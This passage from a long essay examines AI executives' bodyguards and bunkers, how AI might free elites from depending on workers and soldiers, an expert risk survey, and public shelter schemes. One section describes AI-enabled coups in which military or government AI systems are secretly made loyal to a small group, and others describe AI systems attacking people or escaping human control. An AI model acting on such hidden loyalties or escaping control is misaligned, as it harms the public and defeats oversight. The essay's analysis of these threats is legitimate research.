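The leaders of AI companies still depend on thousands of employees, but several have arranged private protection. Press coverage tends to treat bodyguards, reinforced basements and remarks about bunkers as signs of a single plan to escape. Some of this protection is listed in company accounts, but some may never have existed.

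### Security in company filings

Publicly traded American companies must disclose what they pay their top executives, including the cost of personal security. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published its figures in 2026 as it prepared to sell shares. It had spent $2.75 million in 2025 protecting its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lin (2026), in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*, calculated that this was more than four times his base salary. The company spent another $97,055 on private flights required by his security programme, and $1.29 million protecting his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

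Meta, which owns Facebook and develops AI, spent far more on protecting its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In 2025 it paid about $8.5 million in direct security costs and gave him a $14 million allowance to further protect himself and his family. Private flights brought the total to $25.1 million. Zuckerberg was famous long before the current AI boom, so AI explains at most part of the cost.

These sums are small for the companies. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to *Anthropic拿出3208亿，这是为AI灭世论“买单”吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The $4.1 million the company spent on the two Amodeis is about $4 per $1 million of that value. Unlike the players in the dam game, Anthropic can pay for private protection and have almost as much left for making AI safer.

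Anthropic's board decided in 2025 that the Amodeis and their families needed more protection. It cited security studies, growing media attention and "bona fide business-related, heightened security concerns". The threats that became public in 2026 make this explanation believable, although companies have an interest in presenting such spending as a business need rather than a perk.

### Shelters their owners have described

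In December 2023, Wired reported that Zuckerberg was building a 1,400-acre compound on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, with an underground shelter of more than 5,000 square feet. The shelter would have its own energy and food supplies, an escape hatch, and what looked like a blast-resistant door. When Bloomberg asked whether it was a doomsday bunker, Zuckerberg said, "No, I think that's just like a little shelter," and compared it to a basement (Smith, 2024, in Fortune).

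Ron Hubbard, whose company sells bunkers, says he designed the bunker. He told the journalist Holly Baxter, in *Apocalypse now?*, that it covered about 2,000 square feet, cost $2 million at most, and was labeled a storm shelter on the plans. Hubbard has no obvious reason to understate the size of a famous client's bunker, but he was describing a job from about six years earlier, so the design may have grown since. Wired worked from planning documents, according to *一边造AI，一边挖地堡，硅谷精英们在怕什么* (2026), an essay on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

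A storm shelter would make sense on Kauai, which a hurricane devastated in 1992. But Baxter points out that planning permission is hard to get for anything called a bunker. Wired's estimate of $270 million was for the whole compound, although RTÉ's *Bunker Mentality* at one point treats it as the price of the bunker. If Hubbard is right, the shelter accounts for less than 1% of that cost.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told The New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur, California, that he could fly to. Harrison Dupré's *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* describes these as supplies for "AI-inflicted armageddon". But in the original interview Altman also talked about a laboratory-made virus and nuclear war, and his list included potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine.

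Altman has since denied having a bunker. Business Insider reported that at a Wall Street Journal event he admitted only to having "structures" and joked that bunkers might not help in an AI disaster. Ammon News' *OpenAI CEO reveals his safety plan amid ‘people dropping bombs again'* describes a later podcast in which he mentioned "underground concrete, heavy reinforcement basements" during a conversation about war. The public has only Altman's word for what he owns, and he may have been exaggerating in 2016 or playing it down later.

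The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, got part of his protection from a government. New Zealand made him a citizen in 2011 although he had spent only 12 days there, according to RTÉ. Applicants normally have to live in the country for most of five years, but the government of the day valued Thiel's promise to promote New Zealand abroad. Citizenship gave him a form of legal protection, but it did not guarantee that he could build there. In 2022 the local council rejected his plan for a large complex built into the hills of the South Island because of its effect on the landscape.

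### Remarks, guesses and retellings

The most widely quoted remark about an AI bunker comes from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who told colleagues at a meeting in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental tasks. The journalist Karen Hao reported the remark in *Empire of AI* (2025), and Fortune (2025) attributes the account to people who were present. Sutskever thought governments would want the technology so badly that the scientists who built it would need protection. He added that entering the bunker would be optional. He left OpenAI in 2024, and the remark is not evidence that anyone built a bunker.

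The claim that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires have a refuge comes from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who gave the estimate to Evan Osnos for a 2017 New Yorker article. Hoffman was guessing about people he knew, and he said they often combined getting a refuge with buying a holiday home, so a billionaire with a remote ranch could count towards the total without having made any other preparations. People who aren't rich also prepare for disaster. RTÉ cites a US government estimate that 20 million Americans consider themselves "preppers", many of whom live with a regular risk of hurricanes or wildfires.

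In September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that early Anthropic employees had discussed buying remote land in case AI caused a catastrophe. Other outlets retold the story differently. *В Anthropic обсуждали убежище на случай ИИ-катастрофы* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az, places the discussions in the company's early days and states that they did not lead to a purchase. The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026) describes employees as currently scouting for properties.

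The better accounts all report that some early Anthropic employees talked seriously about buying land. DoNews' *Anthropic员工秘密筹划AI失控避难预案* (2026), a bulletin that a computer program wrote for a Chinese site, goes further and describes a secret plan to build hidden shelters. It also includes a reply from Anthropic, which reportedly said that its more than 3,500 employees hold varied views and that such discussions are normal. The bulletin is a poor source for both the plan and the reply.

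Foundations linked to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had invested $500 million in Anthropic before collapsing, had a more ambitious idea. According to court filings from 2023, they discussed buying the Pacific island nation of Nauru and building shelters there for a disaster that killed 50% to 99.99% of humanity. They never carried it out.

### Attacks, threats and public opinion

On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. The authorities charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors allege that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. They also allege that he was carrying a document that advocated killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses.

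Five days later a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee and said an executive was "going to be killed". *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that he told the guard he needed to warn someone. Lin describes three other threats against the company that became public that year. One man believed Anthropic had stolen his work, and another wanted a refund and wrote that he would bring a pistol. A third told the Claude chatbot that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights", but later said he was joking. The first two had personal grievances, and none of the three is known to have mentioned executives' private protection.

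Liferaft, a company that monitors threats for its clients, measured a sevenfold rise in digital threats against AI executives and data centres between late February and May 2026. An increase is plausible, but Lin gives no starting number, and a sevenfold rise from a handful of messages would mean much less than one from thousands. The attack on Altman happened during those months and may have inspired some of the threats.

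Threats are the extreme end of a wider unease. Ellis and colleagues reported that by July 2026 the public was increasingly wary of AI and the changes it was bringing to society.

People's wariness of the technology is not evidence of what they think of AI executives' shelters, or of whether learning about the shelters changes their view of the government, so it cannot be used to test the third link in the claim. An experiment could test it using the method Kriner and Shen used for war casualties. Researchers would tell one random group about an AI leader's shelter, a second about guards a company hired after threats, and a third about neither. They would then ask everyone whether the government is entitled to set the rules for AI, and whether they would obey rules they disliked.

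The executives hold no public office, so even a strong reaction against them might not extend to the government unless people blamed it for letting them create the danger. Some people might now have reason to blame it. When Altman and Amodei asked the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 for an American-led coalition to set AI safety standards, the White House rejected any international framework to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

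### What people say they are angry about

Ellis and colleagues describe a sequence that runs opposite to the third link. Opposition to AI grew, some of it turned into threats, and executives then reconsidered both their security and how they talked about their products.

Anthropic's security costs became public only in October 2026, after the attack on Altman and the rise in threats, so anger about those costs cannot have caused either. But the surge in threats cannot explain all of the spending, because Anthropic has had round-the-clock security since 2024 and its board approved more in 2025. The company has acknowledged threats to employees but has not said when they occurred or disclosed its 2024 spending, so outsiders cannot tell whether threats or growing fame came first. News of Zuckerberg's shelter came out earlier and could have added to general resentment of technology billionaires.

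The critics mostly give other reasons. About a hundred people protested in the rain outside Anthropic's offices on 19 November 2026, the day the company's shares began trading. Digital Journal's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) reports that they denounced the company's race to build more powerful AI. The computer scientist Cal Newport came to favour outside intervention after Anthropic employees seemed willing to risk a catastrophe to pursue their vision. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, is more concerned about data centres, military uses of AI and the fortunes executives are making. Harrison Dupré adds job losses and the harm chatbots have done to some users.

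In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei for repeatedly stressing the dangers of AI, which Baker thought was turning Americans against the technology and new data centres. Amodei agreed that public hostility was a serious problem but attributed it mainly to a crisis of trust. In October Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, cited several such warnings when he asked Anthropic to postpone its sale of shares. According to 凤凰网 (Phoenix), he argued that a company that wants AI to slow down should be equally cautious about its own expansion.

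Because these warnings are made openly, a shelter is also weaker evidence of hidden danger. Anthropic's draft filing for investors devoted about 80 of its 261 pages to risks, including a possible threat to human existence. Someone who had read it would learn little more about the danger from hearing that an employee had looked at a farm.

Some writers object to private escape itself. 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) contrasts Altman's supplies from 2016 with his argument in October 2026 that society must tolerate some bad things, such as hacking and scams, to gain the benefits of AI and keep people free to use it. The essay concludes that AI leaders may decide where to put their own bunkers but have no right to decide how much danger everyone else should accept. Tocqueville and Levi would have expected people to resent this unfairness. However, the essay's objection to imposing a risk without consent would be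 just as strong if Altman had no supplies.

### Bodyguards, bunkers and the incentive to be careful

The security spending reported in company filings is the best-documented part of the record, but it is weak evidence of elite withdrawal from shared risk. A bodyguard protects an executive from an attacker who has singled that person out, which is not a risk the public shares. An executive with a bodyguard would lose just as much in an epidemic or an AI disaster as one without. Guards could weaken an elite's motive to compromise if the danger were a popular revolt, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, but nothing so far suggests that AI executives expect one.

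A shelter against a disaster that its owner is helping to cause would be much closer to moral hazard. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI developer Anthropic and warned that colleagues believed AI could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, publicly confirmed that they earnestly believe AI could do so. If those colleagues also believed that a remote farm would save them, they would have less reason to be careful.

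How much a private shelter weakens the elite's support for public protection depends on the disaster. In the earlier example of a shelter and a public programme, that support depended on the share of the elite's loss that the shelter removed. A shelter would remove almost none of the loss if an AI system killed everyone, and Altman's joke suggests that he understands this. It would be more useful if a criminal used AI to make a virus, or if a cyberattack cut off electricity for a month. Private preparation could therefore make AI leaders less anxious to prevent a serious but survivable disaster, even if they remained as frightened as anyone else of one that would kill everyone.

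In public, AI leaders still appear interested. Amodei has called for slower growth in the abilities of the most advanced AI models, and he and Altman both took the matter to the United Nations. In Hirschman's terms, they have used voice. Their companies have also kept building more powerful models. According to the Huxiu essay, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in early 2026 so that it would have to delay development only if it was well ahead of its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping alone would protect nobody while rivals continued.

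That argument may be self-serving, but it does not depend on having a shelter, because an executive without one would face the same competition. To show that shelters made a difference, researchers would have to compare the decisions of similar AI leaders with and without them, and account for self-selection. Hubbard told Baxter that almost all his clients were strong Christians, that hardly any were on the political left, and that they expected to look after themselves because they did not count on the government. If he is right, many of them had given up on public protection before they bought a bunker.

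A shelter also needs people to defend and maintain it. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff recalls five very rich men, whom he has never named, asking him how to survive the collapse of society. One had arranged for a dozen former Navy SEALs to come to his compound, but the men worried about how to keep their guards loyal once money was worthless. Their ideas included putting combination locks on the food supply and making the guards wear shock collars. According to RTÉ, Rushkoff advised them to start treating their staff as friends, and they rolled their eyes. TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home* reports a more ordinary version of this problem in August 2026, when Anthropic sent employees home because its security contractors might go on strike.

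## How AI could free elites from depending on other people

The rich men who consulted Rushkoff worried about their guards' loyalty because they could not do without guards. If machines could protect a compound and run its owner's businesses, the owner would have less need to keep anybody loyal. Several writers think AI could do the same for people who govern whole countries. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

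1. Rulers have treated people tolerably partly because they needed their work, taxes, military service and consent.
2. AI could do the work, produce the revenue and supply the force.
3. Rulers need consent mainly because people who withdraw it can stop working, paying or fighting.
4. Once AI has replaced those contributions, losing legitimacy would therefore cost rulers less, and they would have less reason to treat people well.

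*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to the economy, culture and the state. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) concentrates on money, while *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) concentrates on force. The step about consent is mostly implicit in these papers, although the conclusion about legitimacy depends on it.

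### Why rulers have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people keep large institutions working in their interests. They do it deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and without trying because the institutions cannot run without them. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. Companies make what ordinary people want because those people earn money by working and spend it. Governments likewise need taxpayers and officials, and even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

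Drago and Laine argue more bluntly that states and companies look after people who bring in taxes or profits, or who can affect who stays in power. On this view, a government builds schools because educated workers pay more tax, and technology companies do their engineers' laundry because they could leave for a competitor. This resembles Olson's encompassing interest, except that with AI a country could prosper and enrich its ruler while most of its people produced nothing.

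Dependence only partly explains why elites treat people better. Drago and Laine also credit Enlightenment ideas about the individual, and the growth of wealth, which made it affordable to help the poor. Elites also don't always treat the people they need well. Slave owners in the American South depended almost entirely on the work of people they treated atrociously. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whose research Kulveit and colleagues cite, found that governments often expanded primary schooling after civil conflict to teach obedience. So dependence gives rulers a reason to control people as well as to please them. It helps people most when they can refuse, as Ford's workers could by quitting.

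### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" is named after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse than other countries. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* summarises research by many scholars linking oil to autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slower growth. One explanation is that a government funded by oil, which political scientists call a rentier state, collects little extra revenue by building a school.

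Like oil, advanced AI takes a lot of capital to produce, is controlled by a few organisations, and could bring in revenue without many workers. Drago and Laine expect its effects to be worse than oil's. Oil runs out, which gives its owners some reason to develop other industries, and extracting it still takes workers. AI keeps improving and could also replace the officials and soldiers that an oil state still employs.

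But oil states vary widely. Drago and Laine themselves quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 by 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

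Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's ruler came to power in 1970 during a rebellion. If Eibl and Hertog are right, oil money frees a ruler from needing taxpayers but not from fearing rebels, and freedom from that fear matters more. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can take such concessions back, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones could remove the threat that produced them. The argument then depends less on who pays for the state than on whether AI makes revolts hopeless.

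Norway is the best-known exception. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Norway was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti which found that countries that were already fairly democratic avoided the political damage oil discoveries did elsewhere. That is encouraging for the rich democracies where many AI companies are based.

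Drago and Laine suggest that one warning sign is government revenue that begins to look like that of resource-rich states. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country. However, the share of revenue is not a reliable sign on its own. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining, yet the two governments have served their people very differently. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference.

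Studies that follow countries over time also disagree. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) found that countries did not generally become more autocratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that the harm to democracy appears after about 1980, once governments had nationalised their oil industries and could keep more of the profit. If they are right, the harm depends on who receives the money. AI so far looks more like oil before nationalisation, because most of the revenue goes to private companies.

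### Can AI replace workers, taxpayers and soldiers?

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI differs because it could compete with people at nearly all mental work, including the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. A company that kept its human staff would lose business to one that didn't. Drago and Laine expect companies to first stop hiring junior employees, then lay off the ones they have, and eventually replace managers. They accept that parents may always prefer human teachers, but doubt that governments would keep paying for schools once education no longer produced taxpayers.

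In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan agree that AI will transform society, but they expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI's abilities improve. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that adoption runs decades behind invention where mistakes are dangerous. Policing and war are such fields, at least for governments that care about mistakes.

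This is a strong objection to predictions that elites will soon stop needing other people. If change is slow, workers and voters would keep their bargaining power for longer and could use it to secure a share of AI's profits. The objection is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which does not assume a sudden jump in AI's abilities. They also believe that competition between states would push even reluctant governments to adopt AI, though a slower pace would give those governments more time to agree on limits.

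The evidence suggests that AI has replaced some workers at the start of their careers but few across the whole economy. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records to show that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same jobs kept their positions. This matches the first stage Drago and Laine describe. But the Budget Lab at Yale (2025) found no discernible disruption to the overall mix of American jobs almost three years after the release of ChatGPT. Both studies predate the much more capable models of 2026.

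In the economic simulations that Kulveit and colleagues draw on, wages rise at first, because the tasks that still require people become more valuable, and then collapse shortly before full automation. Someone watching average pay for signs of trouble could therefore notice it very late.

Evidence on security is also mixed. *AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases helped suppress later unrest. AI can therefore already make police more effective, but it has not made soldiers unnecessary. By many estimates drones cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, yet in 2024 the Ukrainian government lowered the minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 because it needed more troops. Even Anthropic, an AI developer, still relied on human guards in August 2026.

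### What losing legitimacy would still cost

Suppose AI did replace most workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Quasi-voluntary compliance, in Levi's sense, saves a government the expense of chasing every taxpayer. A government that collected most of its revenue from a few AI companies would save little this way, so the public's compliance would be worth less to it. It could also watch everyone else cheaply, which would lower the cost of forcing them to comply.

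AI might also make it easier for rulers to shape what people believe. Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful ideologies have always needed human followers, which limited the damage they could do, because a community that ruined itself could not spread its beliefs. If AI systems wrote and distributed most of what people read, that limit would weaken, and a government could use the same systems to persuade people that it deserved obedience. People might then continue to see the government as legitimate even if it failed to meet Beetham's conditions for real justification.

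However, a ruler who no longer needs the public still has to fear other elites. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings about one in ten. A dictator with automated police would alarm generals, ministers and billionaires, who would have the most to lose. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by Hadshar for people choosing careers, similarly argues that most powerful people have an interest in preventing extreme concentration because they could lose out to their rivals.

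Rivalry among elites gives them a reason to preserve checks on power, but not necessarily to share power with anyone else. Venice's leading families closed their Great Council to most newcomers in 1297, then limited one another's power for five centuries while excluding most Venetians from government. Rivalry could also make each side automate faster for fear of falling behind.

Competition between AI companies may protect ordinary people more. Oil states get rich when oil sells for much more than it costs to extract. If several companies offered equally good AI, competition would push its price down and pass much of the benefit to customers, so no company could collect the kind of income that Drago and Laine fear. This protection would be weaker if one company gained a large lead, or if people had no money left to buy AI.

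Private wealth also depends on courts and public order. A share in an AI company is a legal claim, and its value depends on judges who will enforce it and officials who will obey the judges. In 2003 the Russian state arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the richest man in the country, and it later broke up his oil company. A billionaire who no longer needed workers would still need protection from a government that acted this way, and a government that had lost all public support might be more tempted to confiscate a fortune.

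Courts can protect investors without making rulers answer to the public. The Dubai International Financial Centre, for example, has its own English-language commercial courts in a country without competitive national elections. Elites may therefore want a legal system that works well for property owners, which is a much narrower demand than a government that everyone regards as legitimate.

### Coups and slower power concentration

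Coups have so far needed many people to cooperate. Officers have to pass on orders and soldiers have to follow them, so refusals can stop a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection if military or government AI systems obeyed a particular leader instead of the law, if someone had secretly made them loyal to a small group, or if one group alone controlled the most capable systems. This threatens elected governments as well as the public, since the plotters could come from a company, an army or the government itself.

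Hadshar's guide for 80,000 Hours describes how AI could also concentrate power without a coup. AI could make a few people rich enough to bypass public institutions and make events harder for everyone else to understand. Each problem would make the others worse. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. If AI could do such work, a small group would no longer have to persuade a large workforce that its aims were acceptable.

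In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar said she did not expect countries like the United States to abolish elections. In one possible future she described, people without jobs vote for whichever candidate offers the best state payments. Biased AI systems influence who becomes a candidate, while a small group makes decisions about investment and foreign policy. People may be happy with this because they are getting richer. The third link in the claim would then fail, because people would keep believing in their government after losing most of their influence over it.

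Generous payments might not give that influence back. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people who depend on state payments lack the leverage that taxpayers have over a government that needs their money. They also question whether any human elite would stay in charge. Managers and ministers who handed more and more decisions to AI might lose the ability to understand or reverse those decisions, and so come to depend on AI instead of on other people.

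Even if a small group kept control, the result need not be catastrophic. The group might govern well, other elites might restrain it, or it might lose power after a few years. Drago and Laine's best case is a much richer and more unequal version of Norway, in which everyone lives comfortably but few can change their social position. Predicting something worse requires showing that the people in charge would do serious harm and that nobody could remove them. Hadshar told Qureshi that earlier totalitarian regimes fell partly because they had rivals, and that a single power dominating the world would have none. This is a reason to worry about the most extreme concentration of power, but it applies less to a world with several powerful companies and governments. She also said that if AI stayed at its December 2025 level forever, she would expect only moderate concentration, of a kind that has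 happened before.

### A survey of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk they knew about, participants rated severity by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

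The experts gave power centralisation an average 18.0% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no additional measures (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%). With practical, cost-effective measures, the average fell to 11%. They rated its severity 3.47 out of 5 on average, close to the highest score of 3.49. When everyone chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

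The category covered the unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as dictatorship, so these figures do not mean that experts saw an 18% chance of dictatorship. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a worldwide collapse of democracy, but also financial losses of more than $100 billion, a threshold below 0.1% of the world's yearly output. Two experts could therefore give the same number while imagining very different events.

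The participants may also have been unusually worried. Of the 826 invited people whom the researchers could track, only 163 took part, and other participants volunteered. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. The survey is better evidence of how seriously people who study AI risks take power centralisation than of how likely it is.

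Its results on vulnerability are more relevant to elite withdrawal. For most risks, the experts rated AI users and the public as highly or extremely vulnerable, companies that supply computing power and data as minimally vulnerable, and AI developers as somewhere in between. They gave developers and governments the most responsibility for reducing the risks. Saeri and colleagues call this pattern a moral hazard. But the ratings are for organisations, and a cloud company's ability to survive an AI disaster is weak evidence that its owner would survive.

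### Independence combined with insulation

Insulation lowers a person's exposure to a danger, while independence lowers their need for other people's cooperation. A minister with a bunker is insulated but still needs soldiers and taxpayers. An oil-rich autocrat who lives on a flood plain may need few taxpayers but is still exposed to floods. Insulation gives elites less reason to prevent a disaster, and independence gives them less to fear from public anger afterwards.

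An invented example shows how the two can combine. A flood has a 10% chance of happening and would cost a ruler up to $60 million. A dam would prevent it, and the ruler's share of the price is $1.5 million. A shelter removes most of the ruler's personal loss, and AI that brings in revenue and automates the police removes most of the loss from lost taxes and unrest.

| Ruler's loss in a flood, in $ millions | Personal loss | Lost taxes | Unrest | Total | Expected loss |
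|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shelter nor AI | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 6.0 |
| Shelter only | 2 | 30 | 20 | 52 | 5.2 |
| AI only | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Shelter and AI | 2 | 5 | 5 | 12 | 1.2 |

The ruler still gains from the dam with either the shelter or the AI, but not with both. In this example AI matters much more than the shelter, because most of the ruler's loss came from needing other people. If the ruler's share of the dam cost $3 million, AI alone would end the ruler's support for it.

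Each can also make the other easier. Machines do not catch cholera, so replacing servants with them would have removed one reason the Victorian rich had for wanting clean water in the slums. Automated guards would solve the problem that troubled Rushkoff's clients. Conversely, a ruler who can wait out unrest somewhere safe has more time to replace people who refuse to work.

The combination of independence and insulation would matter most for the fifth link in the claim. Many industrialists needed the people who were angry, but an elite with both qualities would not, and it could more easily respond to unrest by withdrawing further. No elite today has both, so the historical evidence against the fifth link may be a poor guide to a society in which one does.

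### Could anyone escape an AI catastrophe?

Independence and insulation both lose much of their value if AI causes the disaster. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish human extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose all lasting influence over the future. They argue that extinction needs its own explanation, because people live in many places and some might adapt even after a worldwide disaster. These distinctions also help show when private protection could work.

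| Disaster | Would a shelter help its owner? | Would replacing people with AI help? |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic from a virus made with AI | Probably, if supplies lasted | Yes, while the machines kept working |
| Months without electricity after a cyberattack | Yes, for a time | Only with a separate power supply |
| AI systems attack people everywhere | Probably not | No, it could make the owner more vulnerable |
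| AI systems gradually take over important decisions | No | No, it could speed up the loss of control |

Even if some people survived a disaster, the rich could not necessarily arrange to be among them. Remote farmers or islanders might do better than a billionaire whose shelter broke down. The last two rows also show a tension in the argument about independence, because an owner who replaced guards, managers and soldiers with AI would have fewer people to turn to if the AI stopped obeying. The LessWrong commentator made a related objection that Drago and Laine's scenario seems to need AI that can do every job but is somehow still not dangerous. Greater danger from AI itself would leave an elite less able to withdraw from the common risk.

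But elites will act on what they believe, and they may overestimate their protection. They may also see the danger correctly and go ahead anyway. Suppose a company's leader thinks rival companies have a 9% chance of causing a disaster that kills everyone, and that joining the race would raise it to 10%. Staying out would lower the leader's own risk of death by only one percentage point and would mean giving up a share of the profits and influence. The leader might join even without a shelter, although this would also raise the risk for more than eight billion other people by the same amount.

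## Ways of tying elites to the common risk

Laws, taxes and public pressure could give the leader of an AI company more reason to consider the risk to everyone else. Courts, governments and AI companies have tried or proposed several such measures. Some aim to make elites more careful, while others mainly give the public less to resent.

### Making officials use public schools

The most direct way to stop elites from insulating themselves is to forbid it, as groups in the laboratory voted to do. An Indian court tried this with schools in Uttar Pradesh, a state of about 200 million people. The Week reported that the state's schools were short of nearly 300,000 teachers and that most legislators and officials sent their children to private schools, as did two of the ministers responsible for primary education.

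On 18 August 2015, in a group of cases about teacher recruitment, Justice Sudhir Agarwal of the Allahabad High Court (2015) ordered the state to ensure that officials, elected representatives, judges and others on the public payroll sent their children to its own primary schools. Anyone who chose a private school would have to pay the government as much as the school charged. According to LiveLaw's *Send your children to Government Schools; Allahabad High Court to Public Servants*, he thought that only then would they be "serious enough to look into the requirements of these ...". The order puts Hirschman's argument into practice by removing the insulation, the first link in the claim, to prevent the neglect described in the second.

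The state did not carry out the order. Pandey (2015), a campaigner who supported the ruling, wrote that a local education officer had suspended the lead petitioner. India's Ministry of Human Resource Development told Parliament that the court had directed the order to the state government. The following June, Pandey (2016), in *Akhilesh Yadav not keen to implement HC order*, complained that the state had still done nothing. In August 2018 the High Court dismissed a contempt case because its order had required the state only to file a compliance report. ThePrint's *UP officials' kids don't go to govt schools* reports that the Supreme Court then issued a contempt notice to the state's top civil servant, three and a half years after the original ruling.

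The order therefore never tested whether officials would improve schools that their own children attended. The voting records of American legislators with draft-age sons suggest that some would have tried, though they might have improved only the few schools their children went to. The people who had to enforce the rule were also the ones it would have inconvenienced.

DNA objected that the court had overreached, since no petitioner had asked for this remedy. The order would also have restricted many people who were not elite by any definition. The Week found an office messenger who earned 6,000 rupees a month, less than $100, and still paid for private schooling. He had no power to improve the public schools, so making his children attend them would mostly have given them a worse education.

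### A shelter place for every resident

A government can extend protection to everyone instead of taking it away from the elite. A Swiss law of October 1963 required a shelter in every new dwelling, and the country now guarantees a place to all residents, including foreigners and refugees, according to VOA's *Switzerland plans revamp of Cold War-era nuclear bunker network*. The standard is a modest one square metre per person. Under the original rule, anyone who built a home without a shelter had to pay towards places in a public one.

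swissfederalism.ch's *New brochure on population shelters* counts about nine million places in some 370,000 shelters, which is roughly one for each resident. The places are not all where people live, and the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Protective structures* (2025) says that cantons still have gaps to close. Swissinfo puts the fee for not building a shelter at 400 to 800 Swiss francs per person. At that price, nine million places would cost between 3.6 and 7.2 billion francs. This is only a rough guide, because the fee may not cover the full cost of a place, but builders and taxpayers have spread the expense over six decades.

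The Swiss shelter scheme avoids the main problem in the dam game, where players who bought private protection could stop contributing. Developers had to build a shelter for residents or help pay for a public one, so rich people could not opt out of the common programme.

Support for the programme weakened when the danger seemed remote. In 2005 the politician Pierre Kohler tried to abolish the building requirement, calling it a "relic of other times", according to IamExpat's *Is it true that every house in Switzerland has a nuclear fallout*. He failed, but a later reform limited the requirement to larger buildings, those with at least 38 rooms according to The Swiss Times' *Switzerland to phase out private bomb shelters*. Opinion shifted again after Russia invaded Ukraine. In October 2024 the government announced plans to spend more on old shelters, Le News' *Swiss government wants to invest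 in bomb shelters* (2024) reports.

Universal protection acts mainly on the third link, because people have less reason to resent a minister's shelter if they have one too. It doesn't give the minister more reason to prevent a war, and it might give the country as a whole less reason to prevent one. This matters little in Switzerland, which is neutral and has no nuclear weapons, but it would matter more in a country able to start a nuclear war. The Swiss experience also isn't evidence that shelters increase trust, since Switzerland differs from other countries in too many ways.

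The approach depends on effective protection that is cheap enough to give to everyone. Governments could stockpile masks and vaccines against a virus made with AI, but they have nothing comparable to hand out against AI systems that attack people everywhere.

### Taxing people who are spared

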